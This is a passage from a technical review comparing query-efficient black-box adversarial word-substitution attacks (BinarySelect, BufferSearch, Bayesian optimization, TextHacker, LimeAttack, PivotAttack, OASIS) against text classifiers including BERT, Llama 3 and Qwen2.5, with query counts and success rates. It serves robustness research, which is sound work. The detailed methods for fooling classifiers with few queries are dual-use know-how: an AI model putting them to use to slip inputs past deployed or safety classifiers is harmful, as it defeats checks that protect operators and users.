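Ranking the words of an average IMDB review by deletion takes about 215 queries before the attacker changes anything, and PWWS takes more. Several newer methods are designed to find good words to change, or good replacements, with fewer queries. Their main comparisons use the same candidates and constraints for both attacks, so any saving comes from the search.

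### Splitting the text in half

Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, delete long stretches of text instead of single words. The attacker queries the model once with the first half of the text deleted and once with the second half deleted, then searches the half whose deletion lowers the true class's probability more. The attacker repeats this until one word remains. Each split takes two queries, so selecting the first word in a text of W words takes about 2 × log₂(W) queries.

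Finding one important word in a 200-word text takes 14 to 16 queries, compared with 200 for a deletion ranking. The attacker stores every result in a tree and looks for the next word in the unexplored piece whose deletion lowered the probability most. If the important words are spread as widely as possible, finding ten takes 110 queries and finding 23 takes 200. Finding all 200 words takes 199 splits, or 398 queries, about twice as many as a deletion ranking.

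The average case is better. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, BinarySelect found its first ten words with 57 queries, while a deletion ranking needed 231. On AG's News, where texts average 43 words, BinarySelect needed 36 queries and the ranking needed 40.

BinarySelect does not always find the words whose deletion lowers the probability most. Suppose the first half of a text contains one word whose deletion lowers the probability by 0.30, and the second half contains four words that each lower it by 0.10. If the effects add up, deleting the second half lowers the probability by 0.40, so the attacker searches that half and misses the strongest word. In 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, the top word in the deletion ranking was not among the first ten words BinarySelect found.

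Ghosh and Rusert then ran full attacks, using the same WordNet synonyms for both methods. They first let the attacker change at most 15 words, then removed the limit. The table gives success rates against BERT and the average number of queries per attacked text, including failed attacks.

| Dataset | Deletion ranking, 15 words | BinarySelect, 15 words | Deletion ranking, no limit | BinarySelect, no limit |
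|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 52.6%, 222 | 47.1%, 150 | 95.4%, 372 | 94.8%, 415 |
| IMDB | 44.4%, 317 | 28.5%, 173 | 96.1%, 578 | 95.1%, 746 |
| AG's News | 37.1%, 125 | 35.3%, 127 | 76.8%, 196 | 75.7%, 214 |

With the limit, BinarySelect saved many queries on long reviews but successfully attacked fewer of those reviews. Without the limit, the success rates were almost equal, but BinarySelect used more queries on all three datasets. An attacker who can change any number of words can make up for a poor choice by changing more words, but must then test synonyms for each extra word.

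BinarySelect can still suit someone who needs many adversarial examples and does not mind which inputs they come from. With the 15-word limit on Yelp, it averages 318 queries per successful attack, including the queries spent on failed attacks, compared with 422 for the deletion ranking.

An attacker who knew in advance how many words they had to change in a text could pick the better method each time. Ghosh and Rusert simulated this on IMDB against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Using BinarySelect only for texts that needed 30 changes or fewer took 341 queries on average, compared with 407 for a deletion ranking, at the same success rate. A real attacker would have to guess the number of changes, and when Ghosh and Rusert tried to do so from the victim model's confidence in the original text, the attack used at least 419 queries.

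### Switching back to single words

Once the search has narrowed to a short passage, further splitting saves few queries. Belde and colleagues' method, Hybrid Select, therefore stops splitting at a threshold and deletes the remaining words one at a time. The threshold in their main experiments is 10% of the text, and they also try splitting into three or six parts instead of two.

Splitting a 200-word text into three parts at each step gives pieces of about 67 words, then 22, then 7 or 8. The search needs the third split because 22 words is above the threshold of 20. The three splits take nine queries, and deleting each word in the last piece takes seven or eight more.

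A sentence-level version first deletes each sentence in turn to find the most important one, then scores every word in that sentence. For a text with ten sentences of 20 words each, this takes ten queries for the sentences and 20 for the words. The table compares query counts for this text, assuming the attacker stores every score and leaving out the queries for replacements.

| Method | To find the first word | To score all 200 words |
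|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | 200 | 200 |
| BinarySelect | 14 to 16 | 398 |
| Hybrid Select, three parts | 16 or 17 | 239 |
| Sentence-level hybrid | 30 | 210 |

The hybrids need slightly more queries than BinarySelect to find the first word, but they waste far fewer if the attack has to go through the whole text. The sentence-level version does best when the important words share a few sentences. If they all lie in three of the ten sentences, it takes 70 queries to score them.

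Dynamic Select chooses the number of parts based on the length of the text, using whichever number needed the fewest queries on separate validation texts. For IMDB this was three parts for reviews of up to 600 words, two for 600 to 800, and six for longer ones. The reported averages don't include the queries used to choose these settings.

The next table gives results on IMDB with no limit on the number of words changed. All the methods took their synonyms from WordNet, and the sentence-level hybrid split long sentences into three parts. The query averages cover successful attacks only.

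| Victim | Deletion ranking | BinarySelect | Sentence-level hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99%, 425 | 98%, 484 | 98%, 362 |
| DeBERTa | 70%, 303 | 71%, 372 | 71%, 302 |
| GPT-2 | 90%, 593 | 90%, 652 | 98%, 443 |
| GPT-Neo | 98%, 462 | 98%, 583 | 98%, 445 |
| T5 | 99%, 412 | 98%, 480 | 98%, 368 |
| Llama 3 | 98%, 430 | 98%, 547 | 97%, 454 |

Belde and colleagues report that the sentence-level hybrid saves roughly 25% of queries, and illustrate this with a fall from BinarySelect's 484 queries to 362 against DistilBERT. Deletion ranking, the more common method, used 425, so the saving over it is 15%. Across the six victim models, the hybrid saves an average of about 8% over deletion ranking, though it used 6% more queries than deletion ranking against Llama 3.

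Other versions did better on some victims. Against Llama 3, Hybrid Select combined with Dynamic Select used 415 queries with the same 98% success rate as deletion ranking. But it succeeded on only 69% of reviews against GPT-2 and 73% against GPT-Neo. Such low rates are hard to explain when the attacker can eventually replace every word, so those runs may have had a problem. On Yelp, deletion ranking used fewer queries than any of the new methods against GPT-2 and T5.

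The results on short texts are also odd. On MR, Hybrid Select with three parts lowered the average number of queries against DistilBERT from 50 to 38. Ten percent of a 20-word sentence is two words, so the method should behave almost exactly like plain three-way splitting, which used 52.

The hybrids also choose words less well than a full ranking does. The sentence-level version changed 9% of the words in successful attacks on DistilBERT, compared with 7% for deletion ranking. With a limit of 15 changed words, its success rate on IMDB was 41%, compared with 56% for deletion ranking. But it used less than half as many queries (128 against 279), a trade-off much like BinarySelect's.

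### Attention and hashing

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, rank words without deleting any. Like PWWS, they combine a word's importance with the effect of its best replacement, but estimate both with fewer queries.

A separate model with an attention mechanism weights each word by its importance to the prediction. One pass through this model scores the whole text without querying the victim model. The attention model was trained on Yelp for attacks on IMDB, and on IMDB for attacks on Yelp, to imitate an attacker who lacks the victim's training data.

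For the effect of the replacements, they use locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that gives similar vectors the same short code. For each word, the attacker takes four steps:

1. Insert each candidate into the text and discard the versions that fail the constraints.
2. Turn each remaining version into a vector with the Universal Sentence Encoder.
3. Compare the vector with five random directions and write 1 if it points the same way as a direction and 0 if it points away. Versions with the same five digits form a group.
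4. Query one randomly chosen version from each group and record the largest drop in the true class's probability.

The word's final score is this drop multiplied by the word's attention weight. The attacker then replaces words in order of score, querying every candidate for each one as usual, so it can still find a good candidate that the sampling missed.

Two vectors at an angle θ fall on the same side of a random direction with probability 1 − θ/π, so they share all five digits with probability (1 − θ/π)^5. That probability is 59% when the vectors' cosine similarity is 0.95 and 79% when it is 0.99. Maheshwary and colleagues repeat the process with 15 sets of directions and keep the set that produces the fewest groups. In the earlier example of 20 words with five candidates each, PWWS takes 120 queries to rank the words, while hashing takes 40 if each word's candidates fall into two groups.

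They compared their method with four attacks, each time using the candidates and constraints they list for that attack. The table covers three of the comparisons, all with BERT as the target model. MNLI is a textual entailment dataset with short sentences. The query averages again cover only successful attacks.

| Attack and candidate source | IMDB, original search | IMDB, attention and hashing | MNLI, original search | MNLI, attention and hashing |
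|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm, HowNet | 99.0%, 81,351 | 97.4%, 737 | 58.0%, 4,679 | 56.1%, 97 |
| Genetic, word vectors | 66.3%, 7,945 | 71.1%, 379 | 83.8%, 1,547 | 81.9%, 43 |
| PWWS, WordNet | 97.5%, 1,584 | 96.4%, 563 | 96.8%, 190 | 95.1%, 66 |

The particle swarm used 110 times as many queries as the new method on IMDB and scored 1.6 percentage points higher. In the 2020 benchmark, the swarm also used 171 times as many queries as plain deletion ranking on Yelp with HowNet candidates, so most of the gap on IMDB is not specific to attention or hashing. PWWS is a better comparison because it and the new method both rank words. The new method used 64% fewer queries than PWWS on IMDB and scored 1.1 points lower.

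Maheshwary and colleagues also removed parts of the ranking, using WordNet candidates against BERT on IMDB.

| Ranking | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 13.3% | 508 |
| Attention only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851 |
| Hashing only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 695 |
| Both | 96.4% | 7.5% | 563 |

Random order came within six points of the full method and used slightly fewer queries, but it changed almost twice as many words, so a good ranking here mostly improves the quality of the examples. Attention alone used 851 queries, which is puzzling because an order taken entirely from the attention model needs no queries and should lead to the right words sooner than random order. Perhaps that version still queried all the candidates when ranking the words.

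The advantage was larger under a fixed budget. With WordNet candidates and at most 1,000 queries per text, the method successfully attacked at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best older attack, and at least 100 more on Yelp. PWWS averaged 1,584 queries for a successful attack on IMDB, so a limit of 1,000 would have stopped many of its attacks before they succeeded.

### Reusing results from earlier texts

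*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps TextFooler's deletion ranking and instead reduces the number of replacements the attacker tests for each word. It uses the results of earlier attacks on the same victim model to do this.

Suppose the attacker has already replaced "terrible" in many negative reviews and recorded how much each candidate replacement lowered the true class's probability each time. When "terrible" appears in another negative review, the attacker sorts the candidates by average drop, from largest to smallest, and finds the one 30% of the way down the list. The attacker then queries only the candidates that did significantly better than that one under Welch's t-test. Out of 50 candidates, at most 14 can pass. If a word has no record, the attacker queries all of its candidates.

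BufferSearch starts from the same kind of candidate list as TextFooler. Over three datasets and three victim models, it used 32.6% fewer queries on average. Lv and colleagues also tested budgets from 30 to 2,500 queries and found that BufferSearch broke more texts than TextFooler or PWWS at the lower budgets. The differences between the three attacks shrank as the budget grew.

Berger and colleagues tested only short texts, but random substitution has also been compared with BufferSearch on the long reviews in IMDB. Random substitution lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 62.8% with 125 queries and changed 10.7% of the words. BufferSearch lowered it to 11.7% with 502 queries and changed 4.2% of the words. The near tie between random and greedy substitution on MR under strict constraints evidently does not extend to long reviews under looser ones.

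The saving depends on having many texts to attack, because there is no history to use for the first one. Lv and colleagues built the table from 1,000 to 10,000 other texts, and the results improved only slightly as the number grew.

### Choosing each query with a statistical model

All the methods so far choose the word to replace and its replacement separately. The Bayesian optimization attack of Lee and colleagues chooses both together, using the statistical model it fits to earlier results.

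The model is a Gaussian process, which gives both a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty for any text the attacker has not yet tried. It assumes that similar texts have similar scores, where the similarity of texts a and b is proportional to

exp(−d₁/β₁) × exp(−d₂/β₂) × … × exp(−d_W/β_W).

Here dᵢ is 1 if the texts have different words at position i and 0 otherwise. The attacker estimates each βᵢ from the query results. If βᵢ is 0.5, a different word at position i cuts the similarity to 14% of its value, so that position probably has a large effect on the victim's output. If βᵢ is 5, the similarity falls only to 82%. The queries that test replacements therefore also measure each word's importance, so the attacker never has to delete words one by one to estimate it.

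To choose the next query, the attacker calculates each text's expected improvement, which is the average amount it should beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best score is 0.40. Text A has a predicted score of 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and text B has a predicted score of 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected improvement is 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B. The attacker queries B first, even though its predicted score is lower, because it has a fair chance of scoring much higher.

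Each new text differs from the best one so far by a single word, which may be a word the attacker has already replaced, so the attacker can undo an early mistake, as in local search. For long texts, Lee and colleagues divide the words into blocks of 40 and delete each block once to decide where to start. This takes five queries for a 200-word text.

They gave their attack the same candidate replacements as each attack they compared it with. TextFooler's candidates normally change as the text changes, so they computed the lists once, from the original text, and used them for both attacks. This barely changed TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR, which went from 88.7% to 89.2%. With fixed lists, however, the similarity check applied to each replacement separately, not to the finished text.

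The table gives results against BERT for three of the comparisons. The averages include failed attacks.

| Attack and candidate source | MR, original search | MR, Bayesian | IMDB, original search | IMDB, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, WordNet | 82.0%, 143 | 88.3%, 94 | 97.6%, 1,672 | 99.6%, 449 |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | 90.9%, 6,299 | 90.9%, 403 | 100%, 113,343 | 100%, 352 |
| Attention and hashing, WordNet | not tested | not tested | 96.3%, 557 | 98.9%, 372 |

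With HowNet candidates, the Bayesian attack and the swarm attack had identical success rates on both datasets, probably because both had broken nearly every text that could be broken. The swarm attack used up to 300 times as many queries. The Bayesian attack also had a higher success rate than the attention and hashing method and used fewer queries, without needing a model trained on similar data.

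The Bayesian attack's lead in success rate was largest on a victim model that was harder to attack. Against BERT-large on Yelp, with word-vector candidates, TextFooler succeeded on 68.8% of reviews with 924 queries, while the Bayesian attack succeeded on 93.9% with 548 queries. On IMDB, where TextFooler succeeded on 97.2% of reviews against the same kind of model, the Bayesian attack raised the success rate by only 1.5 points.

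### Savings at the same success rate

Three of the methods have been compared directly with TextFooler in attacks on BERT. TextFooler averaged 1,130 queries on IMDB in one paper, 694 in another and 712 in the third, so the table gives the change from TextFooler within each paper. The short texts come from MNLI for the method that uses attention and hashing, and from MR for the other two.

| Method | IMDB | Yelp | Short texts |
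|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and hashing | 34% fewer queries, −0.4 points | 33% fewer, −1.4 points | 12% fewer, +0.3 points |
| BufferSearch | 28% fewer, −0.6 points | 31% fewer, −1.3 points | 40% fewer, −1.1 points |
| Bayesian optimization | 52% fewer, +0.5 points | 31% fewer, +6.3 points | 42% fewer, +6.5 points |

The Bayesian attack is the only one that saved queries on every dataset with no loss of success. The other two usually lost about a point of success rate, a small loss for a saving of around 30% of queries. BinarySelect saved queries only where it also broke fewer texts, so it does not belong with these three. The hybrids come closer to qualifying, but their saving over deletion ranking is small and varies with the victim model.

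Hashing should save more on long texts, because replacing one word in 200 barely changes the vector for the whole text, so most candidates end up in the same group. BufferSearch saves a smaller share on long texts because it doesn't reduce the queries used for the deletion ranking. If we subtract one query per word for the ranking, using average lengths of 20 words for MR and 215 for IMDB, BufferSearch cut the remaining queries by 47% on MR and 40% on IMDB. These figures are much closer together than the overall savings of 40% and 28%.

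Some savings also depend on resources that the query count leaves out. The attention model needs labelled training data from a similar task, which is easy to find for film reviews but may not be for a company's private categories. It contributes less than the hashing, which needs only a general-purpose sentence encoder. With WordNet candidates on IMDB, hashing alone lowered PWWS's 1,584 queries to 695, and the attention model removed another 132. Even with the extra computation, Maheshwary and colleagues measured a running time of one hour for their attack on 500 Yelp texts, compared with three hours for PWWS and two and a half for TextFooler.

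*SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that query-based attacks still need too many queries for real applications and proposes a transfer-based attack, in which the attacker creates examples using other models and then tries them on the victim. Ordinary adversarial examples often transfer poorly. When Lv and colleagues tested BERT on MR examples made against a convolutional network, its accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 85.7%. Attacking BERT directly, with about 86 queries per sentence, lowered its accuracy to 10.5%.

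## Comparisons in which the model returns only a label

The attacks that save queries, from BufferSearch to Bayesian optimization, all depend on the victim model's probabilities, which a label-only attack has to do without. According to Guo and colleagues, most real services don't provide these probabilities.

### Why a single replacement gives little information

Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 for its true class, positive, and three word replacements lower that to 0.70, 0.55 and then 0.40. An attacker who sees the scores knows after each replacement that the search is getting closer. An attacker who sees only labels gets "positive" after the first two replacements and "negative" after the third, and so can't tell the first two from useless ones.

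In the earlier 20-word example, greedy search would usually get the same label for all 100 candidates in its first round and have no basis for choosing among them. Deletion ranking would rank all 20 words equally. A genetic algorithm that picks parents by score would pick them at random. If the attack needs three replacements, the labels don't show which of the 142,500 possible combinations come close to changing the label.

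Labels are more informative once the victim model misclassifies a text. In the example, restoring the third word raises the probability to 0.55 and changes the label back, while restoring a word that never mattered leaves the label wrong. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to learn which words matter.

### Starting from a heavily changed text

Most label-only attacks therefore begin with a text that has too many changes and then remove some. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, introduced an early version, usually called HLBB, before their work on attention and hashing. It has three steps:

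1. Replace random words with random synonyms until the label changes or 30% of the words have changed.
2. Put original words back, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original in meaning, and stop before the label changes back.
3. Improve the remaining replacements with a genetic algorithm that uses similarity to the original as its score.

The attacker can compute similarity without querying the victim model, so the search again has a gradual measure of progress. The attacker needs queries only to check that each new text still fools the model.

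HLBB decides once in what order to restore the changed words. With eight changed words, this takes eight queries, plus up to eight more to restore them. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) chooses again after every restoration, because each restored word changes how much the others matter. If it queries every remaining word in each round, it needs up to 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 queries. The choice between importance ranking and greedy search involves much the same trade-off.

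HQA-Attack then looks for better synonyms for the words that are still changed. It tries a few at random and, among those that still fool the victim, keeps the one most similar to the original. It uses further similarity comparisons, which need no queries, to decide which direction to search among the word vectors for a better one.

These attacks first find a text that the model mislabels and then improve it, so their success rates mean little without a limit on changed words. Guo and colleagues gave five label-only attacks the same random starting method and set no such limit. Against BERT on MR, all five had a success rate of 90.7% with 50 queries, compared with 13.7% for TextFooler, which had access to scores. But the five attacks changed between 14% and 31% of the words. When volunteers labelled MR examples made with 100 queries, they gave the original label only 63% to 70% of the time,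 depending on the attack.

### TextHacker and the size of the population

TextHacker also starts with random replacements, then keeps a table of weights for words and their synonyms. After each change, the attacker checks whether the text still fools the victim. If it does, the new word gains weight and the old one loses twice as much, which marks that position as unimportant. If the label changes back, the attacker reverses the adjustments. The attacker mostly tries to restore or replace words at positions with low weights, and also combines texts from a population of four.

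The weights mainly reduce the number of changed words. Removing them in attacks against BERT on IMDB lowered the success rate only from 81.5% to 79.6% but raised the share of changed words from 3.4% to 6.2%.

Yu and colleagues compared TextHacker with two score-based methods, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm, counting an attack as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words. With budgets of up to 2,000 queries on IMDB, both score-based methods succeeded far less often than the label-only attacks. At 2,000 queries, the genetic algorithm succeeded 50.9% of the time and particle swarm 60.3%. Their success rates rose quickly with larger budgets but stayed below TextHacker's.

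Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a population of 30 uses so many queries per round that a tight budget ends the search early. The label-only attacks have a text that fools the victim model before they build a population. Results with two population sizes support this explanation. Each cell gives the success rate and the share of words changed.

| Attack | Population of 4 | Population of 30 |
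|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, with scores | 88.2%, 9.4% | 35.5%, 3.4% |
| Particle swarm, with scores | 75.6%, 6.4% | 47.3%, 2.8% |
| HLBB, labels only | 65.3%, 4.5% | 77.0%, 4.8% |
| TextHacker, labels only | 81.5%, 3.4% | 80.6%, 4.7% |

With a population of four, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often than TextHacker, although it changed nearly three times as many words. The lag below 2,000 queries is therefore evidence that the usual population is too large for such a budget, not that label-only search is better than score-based search. On short texts, the particle swarm did slightly better than TextHacker even in the main comparison (74.4% against 73.1% when attacking BERT on MR).

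### Starting from the original text

*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the original text instead. To rank the words, it masks several at a time, which changes the label more often than deleting one. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present, and uses the coefficients as importance scores. The number of masked texts equals the number of words, so the ranking takes as many queries as a deletion ranking.

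LimeAttack uses beam search with a width of 10 to choose word replacements. The model returns no scores for ranking the texts, so LimeAttack keeps some of those most similar to the original, some of the least similar, and some chosen at random. Keeping only the most similar texts lowered the success rate against BERT on MR from 39.3% to 35.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also ran LimeAttack and TextFooler under the same settings with no query budget, which gives a rough idea of how much it helps an attack to see the model's scores. Against BERT on MR, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.6% of inputs using 821 queries, and TextFooler succeeded on 46.5% using 51. Against a convolutional network on SST-2, both succeeded on 51.0%, but LimeAttack used 150 queries and TextFooler used 52. LimeAttack needed between three and sixteen times as many queries for about the same success rate, though some of the difference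 comes from its wide beam.

Their comparison of label-only attacks is the best controlled of those discussed here. Every attack took its 50 candidates per word from counter-fitted vectors, attacked the same 1,000 texts, and could make up to 100 queries and change up to 10% of the words. With the same candidates, the starting point of the search made little difference. LimeAttack had the highest success rate in all 15 settings, but it led the next best attack by only 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Against BERT on MR, it reached 29.2%, and the four attacks that start from a heavily changed text reached 26.5% to 27.0%.

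That comparison did not require a minimum similarity, and LimeAttack's examples were less similar to the originals than those of three of the other attacks. A strict minimum could therefore remove LimeAttack's lead.

### PivotAttack

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, look for groups of words that hold the prediction in place. If the label usually stays the same when the attacker keeps a group and masks other words at random, the group is a pivot set. The measure is

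p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when the words in S stay,

and the target is 0.85. In one MR example, "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not enough to reach the target, but keeping "great" and "character" was.

The search adds one word at a time, each time choosing the group with the highest estimated p_S. Liang and colleagues treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler decides which slot machines to play. Each possible group is a machine, and each query is one play. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on p_S for each group and uses its next queries on the groups that are hardest to tell apart. This stage can use up to 80% of the budget. The attacker then replaces the pivot words with near neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, and moves on to other words if any queries remain.

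Keeping the words in a pivot set is enough to preserve the label, but replacing them may not change it. If a review calls a film both "great" and "wonderful", either word may be enough for a positive label, so the label may stay positive when only one is replaced.

The table gives success rates with 100 queries. The second figure in each cell is for the best of seven other label-only attacks. "Zero-shot" means the language model received only written instructions, with no training on the task.

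| Victim | MR | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50.6% / 48.3% | 37.8% / 36.5% | 16.8% / 14.5% |
| BERT | 47.5% / 41.3% | 30.6% / 27.2% | 9.7% / 9.7% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 62.2% / 60.3% | 54.6% / 53.8% | 39.8% / 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 32.1% / 30.0% | 29.6% / 26.8% | 3.9% / 3.7% |

PivotAttack had the highest success rate in 35 of the 40 combinations of eight victim models and five datasets, tied for the highest in three and lost in two. Its median lead was less than one percentage point.

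The limit on changed words may explain some of that lead. PivotAttack starts with a limit of 10% but relaxes it while queries remain. When Liang and colleagues fixed the limit at 10%, the success rate against the LSTM fell from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp, slightly below the best competing attack in the table on both datasets. The comparison is fair only if the other attacks could also relax their limits.

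The bandit algorithm's guarantee is very weak with these settings. It ensures only that the chosen group's p_S is within 0.9 of the best, with a probability of at least 15%. The algorithm also has little data, because this stage allows at most 80 queries and an average Yelp review has 133 words. Still, the pivot set helps. Replacing it with random words lowered the success rate against the LSTM by 4.6 points on MR and 3.1 on Yelp.

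Liang and colleagues also tested budgets from 50 to 500 queries on MR and SST-2. PivotAttack stayed ahead of the other attacks, and its lead tended to grow with the budget. Liang and colleagues attribute this to better estimates of p_S. The flexible limit also affects these results.

### OASIS and the choice of attack

Chen and colleagues tested seven label-only attacks, allowing up to 1,000 queries per text. An attack counted as a success only if it changed at most 10% of the words and the result had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. They also ran three of the attacks in sequence, a method they call OASIS. Each attack in the sequence starts from the original text and can use only the queries left over from the earlier attacks.

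A genetic algorithm chose the sequence by balancing success rate against the number of changed words on 100 MR sentences, with BERT as the victim. It selected HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard uses a separate model to pick important words and a masked language model, which fills in blanks, to suggest replacements. Only 210 ordered sequences of three attacks are possible, so the genetic algorithm, with 30 sequences in each of 10 generations, may not have saved much work over testing them all.

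The success rates on SST-2 show how much the ranking depends on the victim.

| Victim | HQA-Attack | LeapAttack | LimeAttack | VIWHard | TextHacker | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 36.5% | 36.5% | 35.3% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 52.3% |
| LSTM | 28.4% | 29.6% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.4% | 38.7% |
| DistilBERT | 43.8% | 18.7% | 31.6% | 25.8% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 18.5% | 34.6% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 17.1% | 48.7% |
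| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 37.5% | 35.4% | 22.9% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 42.0% |

HQA-Attack beats LimeAttack by 12 points on DistilBERT but loses to it by 29 on zero-shot Qwen2.5. When Qwen2.5 is fine-tuned, HQA-Attack is ahead again. On the three other datasets too, LimeAttack is the best single attack on the zero-shot model and HQA-Attack is the best on the fine-tuned one. A researcher who chose an attack based on its DistilBERT results would greatly overestimate how robust the zero-shot model is.

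OASIS beat the best single attack in all 20 settings, by a median of about three points. The gain is much larger for someone who doesn't know in advance which attack works best on the victim model. On SST-2 with zero-shot Qwen2.5, always using HQA-Attack would give 18.5% instead of 48.7%.

### Attacks that succeed on different inputs

Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 inputs. Attack B breaks 38, but A also breaks 35 of those, so A and B together break 43. Attack C breaks only 20, but A breaks just five of those, so A and C together break 55, more than the two strongest attacks do. A robustness test that used only A would count 60 inputs as safe, although C breaks 15 of them.

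Chen and colleagues found that the three strongest single attacks on their 100 MR sentences, HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, broke many of the same inputs. Running those three in sequence gave 49.5% on Yahoo with fine-tuned Qwen2.5, compared with 56.5% for OASIS.

On SST-2 with the convolutional network, none of the three attacks in OASIS succeeded on more than 36.5% of inputs when run alone, but the sequence reached 52.3%, so they must have broken different inputs. However, all three involve random choices, so a second run of HQA-Attack might also break some inputs that the first one missed. Comparing OASIS with three runs of HQA-Attack under the same total budget would show how much of the gain comes from combining different methods.

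Under a shared query budget, running several attacks in sequence can also do worse than running one of them alone. On Yahoo with fine-tuned Qwen2.5, VIWHard followed by HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer succeeded on 27.3% of texts, while HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8%. VIWHard probably used most of the queries before HQA-Attack could start.

That doesn't explain the 49.5% for the three strongest attacks, because HQA-Attack went first in that sequence and had the whole budget. Apart from chance, the sequence should have done at least as well as HQA-Attack alone. The single attacks and the sequences may have run under slightly different conditions, so OASIS's 0.7-point lead over HQA-Attack in this setting is weak evidence that the sequence helped.

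### Shared limits, different candidates

The common budget and quality limits make these comparisons much fairer than the early ones between complete attacks, but the search spaces still differ. TextHacker takes its candidate words from counter-fitted vectors, VIWHard takes them from a masked language model, and OASIS can use both sources. VIWHard may therefore succeed where another attack fails because it has a better word available. The same problem affects PivotAttack's comparison with VIWHard.

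In all four examples that Chen and colleagues publish, HQA-Attack and VIWHard replaced the same word but chose different substitutes. In one, VIWHard's "roughly" changed the label, whereas HQA-Attack's "harshly" did not. Different candidate lists could explain these differences as well as different search methods could.

Shared limits also don't ensure valid results. OASIS counted a text containing the words "coldly are now two signs" as a success, though the phrase is barely English.

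Results from different papers are even harder to compare. Against BERT on MR with 100 queries, LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2% of inputs in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 40.1% in Liang and colleagues' tests. Against zero-shot Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, it succeeded on 92.7% with 100 queries in Liang and colleagues' tests, but on 49.4% with 1,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' tests, which required a similarity of at least 0.9. These differences are far larger than most gaps between attacks within a single paper.
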